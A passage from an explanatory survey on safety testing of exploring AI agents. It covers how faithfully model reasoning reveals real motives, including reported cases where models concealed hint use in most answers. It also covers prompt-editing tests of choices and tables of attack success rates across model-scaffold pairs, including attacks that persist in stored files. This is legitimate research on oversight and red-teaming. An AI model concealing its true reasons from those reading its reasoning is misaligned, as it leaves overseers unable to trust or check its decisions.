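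Intelligent Go-Explore also presents its archive as a numbered list. A state's position in that list could therefore affect whether GPT-4 picks it, even if GPT-4's explanation mentions only the key the agent is holding.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more open about their reasons, but not reliably so. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes tests with six kinds of hint, in which models disclosed using the hint in well under 20% of cases. The researchers who ran those tests concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal unwanted behavior but can't rule it out.

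Explanations may be more trustworthy for hard choices. The same paper cites evidence that written reasoning affects the answer more when a problem takes more computation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested three models whose written steps usually had little effect on their answers. The steps mattered most when the model had to weigh conflicting information, such as a review that praised a film's story and criticized its acting. Even then, only 28% to 35% of the steps were necessary for the answer. Choosing between a state with a key and one with more unexplored exits involves a similar trade-off, so the written reasoning probably has some influence on that choice. A harmless explanation is still only weak evidence that the choice was safe, though an alarming one would be worth investigating.

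### Testing a choice by editing the prompt

Researchers can also change the input and see whether the choice changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that does this for unexpected behavior. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the names caused it.

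This method suits an agent with an archive because the scaffold can save each selection prompt and rerun it. A researcher could shuffle the list, delete the word "key" from one description or change the agent's health from low to full, and collect 30 answers to each version. If shuffling changed the choice as much as deleting "key" did, the model's stated interest in the key would look doubtful. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such edits, at about $1 to $2.

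Reading a model's activations isn't yet a good substitute for editing its prompt and seeing whether its behavior changes. Researchers gave a second model three kinds of tools for interpreting activations and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the first model's behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. But editing prompts shows only which words affect a choice, not how the network uses them, so it can't settle whether the model is searching internally.

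### Safety results for one pair may not hold for another

Behavior depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a safety test of one combination may be misleading about another. Bai and colleagues ran four models in three scaffolds. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

| | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
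| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but attacks on it succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw, where MiniMax M3 was clearly safer. Someone who tested only one scaffold could have picked the wrong model for another.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average. In about 60,000 tests of six models, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in safety results. Two of the three scaffolds changed the overall score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points.

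These averages hide large differences between models. On questions that tested whether a model would tell users what they wanted to hear, the scaffold that split up questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average of these two changes is a gain of one point. Part of the effect came from the test, because the scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

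This testing may matter most for more capable models. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold affected safety more in stronger models than in weaker ones. Ability was also a poor guide to safety. In the same scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 97.2% of the matching competence tests, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

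An agent that explores poses a further problem for safety testing because its scaffold changes as it runs, with new states added to the archive and new skills to the library. An agent that passed a safety test with an empty library would need another test once it had filled the library with its own skills. An attacker's influence can also persist in stored files or settings, as it did in 18.8% of runs with Nanobot and 4.0% with Hermes in Bai and colleagues' tests of GLM-5.2.
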